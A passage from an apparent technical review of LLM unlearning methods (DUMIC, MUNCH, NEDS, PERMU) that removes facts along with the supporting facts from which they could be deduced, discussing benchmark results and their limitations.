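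These results are less discouraging than they look, because the methods trained only on the target fact. The training didn't specify which supporting facts to remove, so Wu and colleagues increased its strength until enough of them disappeared as a side effect. The experiment therefore measures the damage done by an untargeted method, and a method that targeted the right facts might do less. On the other hand, 80% recall can provide very little protection. Removing only the fact that Anna is Ben's mother removes 50% of the set in the table's third row, but the target fact can still be deduced. A later version of the paper adds a separate measure of success and some real-world facts, and reaches the same conclusion.

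This test covers only deductions. It is the most independent test in this section, because Wu and colleagues compared other people's methods and had none of their own to promote.

### Choosing where to cut

Wang and colleagues, whose formula makes a path only as strong as its weakest fact, try to choose the cuts in advance. Their method, DUMIC, has three stages:

1. *Search.* It asks the model for facts related to the target's subject, then for facts about the items in the answers, until it reaches the target's object. It also reads the model's middle layers for related names that the answers left out.
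2. *Select.* A second language model judges whether the facts on each path really imply the target. DUMIC discards paths that don't, as well as facts in which the original model has little confidence.
3. *Sever.* It finds the cheapest set of facts that breaks every remaining path, and an ordinary unlearning method removes this set along with the target.

The cost of a cut is the model's total confidence in the removed facts,

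$$C^* = \arg\min_{C} \sum_{t \in C} u(t),$$

where $C$ must contain at least one fact from every path. Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.9 that Ben is Carl's father, 0.8 that Dora is Ben's full sister, 0.4 that Anna is Ben's mother and 0.3 that Anna is Dora's mother. Removing the fact about Carl's father costs 0.9, while removing the two facts about Anna costs 0.7. DUMIC would remove the two about Anna, although a cut of one fact is available. Confidence is only a rough stand-in for value, because a model can be sure of trivia and unsure of something useful.

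Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books, in versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 with about 30 billion parameters. They chose the facts with the most supporting paths. On Qwen, the minimum cut added 136 facts to the 100 targets, compared with 516 for removing every supporting fact the search found. The table gives the results for NPO with extra training on retained facts. The first figure in each cell is the forgetting score, which measures how far the supporting paths were weakened. The second is the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer stayed the same.

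| Facts removed | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 56%, 95% | 39%, 93% |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 88%, 89% | 58%, 84% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 95%, 61% | 100%, 20% |

On Qwen, the cut achieved most of the forgetting with much smaller drawbacks. It worked less well on Gemma, where much of the supporting knowledge remained.

The forgetting score can mislead because it treats a path as fully cut if the model gets any fact on it wrong. When gradient ascent removed all the supporting facts from Gemma, the score was 100% even though the model was broken. It no longer gave its original answer to any nearby question and scored zero on a reasoning test. The score also comes from questions about the supporting facts. Nobody tested directly whether the models could deduce the targets.

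Part of DUMIC's advantage came from having more training examples. When Wang and colleagues expanded the targets-only set on Qwen to the same 236 examples, the forgetting score rose from 56% to 72%, about half the way to DUMIC's 88%. For plain NPO, the extra examples accounted for three quarters of the improvement. DUMIC still scored 3 to 17 points higher with all five unlearning methods, but it also changed more answers about nearby facts with each one.

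A cut can only break paths that the search has found. Reading the middle layers raised the number of valid paths found in Gemma from 828 to 1,376, but a reference graph built from the books contained 2,794. The method also became less effective as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average forgetting score fell from 99% for 50 targets to 73% for 200.

Outside family trees, it may be impossible to list all the paths. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* gives the example of a model that no longer contains the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but still contains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Together, these facts make it a very good guess that Fuji is a volcano, though not a certainty, because meteorites form craters too. The mountain's shape and its history of eruptions point to the same answer. A developer could keep removing facts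 about Fuji, or general knowledge of geology, but neither approach has an obvious stopping point. Wu and colleagues' rules and Wang and colleagues' second language model are better suited to relationships with a definite logic, such as parents and siblings.

### Checking each step of a question

Choi and colleagues leave the routes in place and guard them. After finding that unlearning barely affected multi-hop questions, they developed MUNCH, which checks a question in four steps:

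1. GPT-4o splits it into single-hop questions. "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?" would become a question about who runs Tesla and a question about where that person was born.
2. The original model, from before unlearning, answers the parts in order.
3. The unlearned model calculates how improbable it finds each of those answers. An answer that unlearning targeted should look very improbable.
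4. If any answer is too improbable, the system replies that it doesn't know. Otherwise it gives the last answer.

To save computation, the system first compares each part with a stored list of the removed facts and refuses if it finds a close match.

Choi and colleagues tested this on chains of two to four facts, adapted from MQuAKE, usually with one fact removed. After NPO with training on retained facts, Llama 3.1 8B still ranked the right answer first on 90.0% of the chains that contained a removed fact. MUNCH lowered this to 7.4%, and the figure was between 7% and 11% across two models and three unlearning methods. MUNCH also lowered performance by 9 to 15 percentage points on multi-hop questions that the system should have answered.

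The check works whether the removed link comes at the beginning or the end of a chain. It would probably miss detours such as the question about Tabitha King's husband, which has only one part and an answer the developer never targeted. It also can't stop someone from asking for the premises of a deduction in separate questions and combining the answers.

MUNCH's main limitation is that the original model, with all its knowledge intact, answers the questions. MUNCH is a filter around that model, and the unlearned model only helps decide when to refuse. Like other filters, MUNCH offers no protection once a company publishes the weights. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the knowledge stays in the parameters, but they consider it risky to train away all multi-hop knowledge because everything a model knows might be connected by some number of hops.

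The researchers tested their own method, and their best comparison was a knowledge-editing system they had adapted. One of their examples shows how a guess can be mistaken for leakage. When asked which continent the Castres Olympique rugby team's country is in, the original model placed the team in the United Kingdom instead of France but still correctly answered "Europe".

### Protecting the neighbouring facts

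A more thorough method does more damage nearby partly because similar questions have similar representations inside the model. Dahal and colleagues express this as an inequality. Let $z_i$ be the representation of a question about the removed fact and $z_j$ that of another question. If training changes the weights by $\Delta\theta$ and moves the first representation by $\Delta z_i$, the second moves by at least

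$$\lVert \Delta z_j \rVert \ge \lVert \Delta z_i \rVert - L\,\lVert z_j - z_i \rVert\,\lVert \Delta\theta \rVert,$$

where $L$ is a constant that depends on the model. The closer the two questions are, the more the second has to move with the first. This helps when the second question is a rewording of the first, and does harm when it concerns a fact that the model should keep.

Their method, NEDS, therefore holds the neighbours in place. For each removed fact, it selects the ten facts most similar in meaning from the surrounding part of a knowledge graph. It then applies NPO to the removed fact and ordinary training to the neighbours:

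$$L_{\text{NEDS}} = L_{\text{NPO}} + \lambda \sum_{n=1}^{10} w_n \left[-\log P_\theta(y_n \mid x_n)\right].$$

Here $x_n$ and $y_n$ are the question and answer for neighbour $n$, $w_n$ is its weight, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method protects the neighbours as a whole.

After NEDS, Llama 3 8B failed on every direct, reworded and multi-hop question about the removed facts, but it still answered 27.5% of the reversed questions. After plain NPO, it could still answer most of the multi-hop questions.

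NEDS was designed to preserve nearby facts, so it is odd that it blocked every chain that runs through them. It may have weakened every copy of the removed link, or it may have made the model worse at multi-hop questions in general.

It is also unclear how much NEDS harms the knowledge the model is meant to keep. The model answered 72.8% of the questions about retained facts before unlearning and 69.8% after NEDS, a loss of only 3 points. But after plain NPO it answered 93.8%. Unlearning can't have taught it new facts, so the training probably made it better at answering in the expected form. NEDS should have had the same benefit, so the real loss may be closer to 24 points than to 3.

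Those retained facts were also relatively safe from damage. They concern the same subject as the removed fact, but Dahal and colleagues chose objects more than three links away from the removed answer and excluded any fact that might help to reconstruct it. If the removed fact is that Einstein won a Nobel Prize, the test might include a question about his connection with Germany. The test leaves out the intermediate facts that indirect questions rely on, and whether those survive matters most here. Dahal and colleagues built both the method and the test, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

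FAITHUN, the test with the questions about Tom Cruise and Andy Warhol, covers chains that begin with the removed link but not detours or deductions.

### Making the subject unrecognizable

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, compare 15 unlearning methods on facts related to the removed one. If the model should forget that Prince William is Prince Charles's son, they also expect it to fail on four kinds of related question: a rewording, a version that calls the father Charles Philip Arthur George, the reversed question of who William's father is, and a question asking for the birthday of Charles's son. The first two are rewordings in the sense used here, and the last is a chain that begins with the removed link. The birthday example is not ideal, because Charles has two sons, and a model that had forgotten William was one of them could truthfully give Harry's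 birthday.

They found that the models could still recall paraphrases of the removed answers and that the middle layers still contained the target facts. For example, an unlearned model might avoid the exact words of the original answer but keep assigning high probabilities to other words for the same thing.

Their own method, PERMU, is designed to lower all of those probabilities together. It finds the words in a question that most affect the model's answer, usually part of the subject's name, and adds random noise to their representations before the first layer. Meng and colleagues used the same kind of noise to find where models store facts. The noise prevents the model from recalling the fact, so its predictions depend mostly on grammar and context. PERMU subtracts the original predictions from these disrupted ones and trains the model towards the difference. This lowers the probability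 of any word that the fact had made more likely, including paraphrases and related terms.

Wang, Jing and colleagues report that PERMU improves removal of the target facts by up to 50.40% and removal of related knowledge by up to 40.73%. These are the best cases across several data sets and models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, so typical gains must be smaller. The 2025 version of *Erasing Without Remembering* uses a single score to measure what the models kept, combining facts from the same data set with questions about real authors and general knowledge, so a model could lose many facts about the target's family and still score well. The finding about the 15 earlier methods is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how well PERMU works. Neither part of the paper tests detours or deductions.

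### How the model first learned the fact

All these methods start from a finished model, but how easily a fact can be removed also depends on the text the model learned it from. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) trained models on sets of invented facts, presenting the same facts in different ways. One set had 862 facts about the families and lives of 100 people, and another had 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors. The researchers tried to remove some of the facts with gradient ascent and task vectors, at many strengths, and measured how much other knowledge the models lost at each degree of forgetting.

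Facts that the models had learned in three phrasings were harder to remove than facts learned in one. But removal became easier when the facts to keep had been learned in three phrasings. When all the facts had three phrasings, the second effect outweighed the first, so the trade-off between removing some facts and keeping others improved. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri had thought this might happen, because earlier research suggests that varied phrasings lead a model to store knowledge in a more organized form.

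The arrangement of facts in a passage mattered too. Removing one fact from a paragraph when the model had to keep the others was significantly harder than removing everything in the paragraph or removing one fact that had a sentence to itself.

Deep unlearning may have to remove one fact from a passage that states several, which is the hardest kind of removal. For example, one of the invented biographies gives Richard Perry's job, wife, four children and parents in a single passage, and the smallest cut might be just one of those relationships. Removing the whole passage would be easier but would lose far more knowledge. So the cut that loses the least knowledge on a graph, where every link is separate, may not do so in a model that learned several links from the same sentences. Filtering training data avoids this difficulty because it discards whole documents.

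The result also affects comparisons between unlearning methods, since a method may look better on one test than another simply because the training text was easier to undo. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that developers who add private records to a model should write each fact in several ways and use separate sentences for facts they might later have to remove. That is practical for a company's own records but not for text from the web, where facts about Stephen King are scattered through reviews, interviews and biographies. The experiments covered only facts added to already trained models of up to 7 billion parameters, so it is still unknown whether phrasing has the same effect on facts from the original training.
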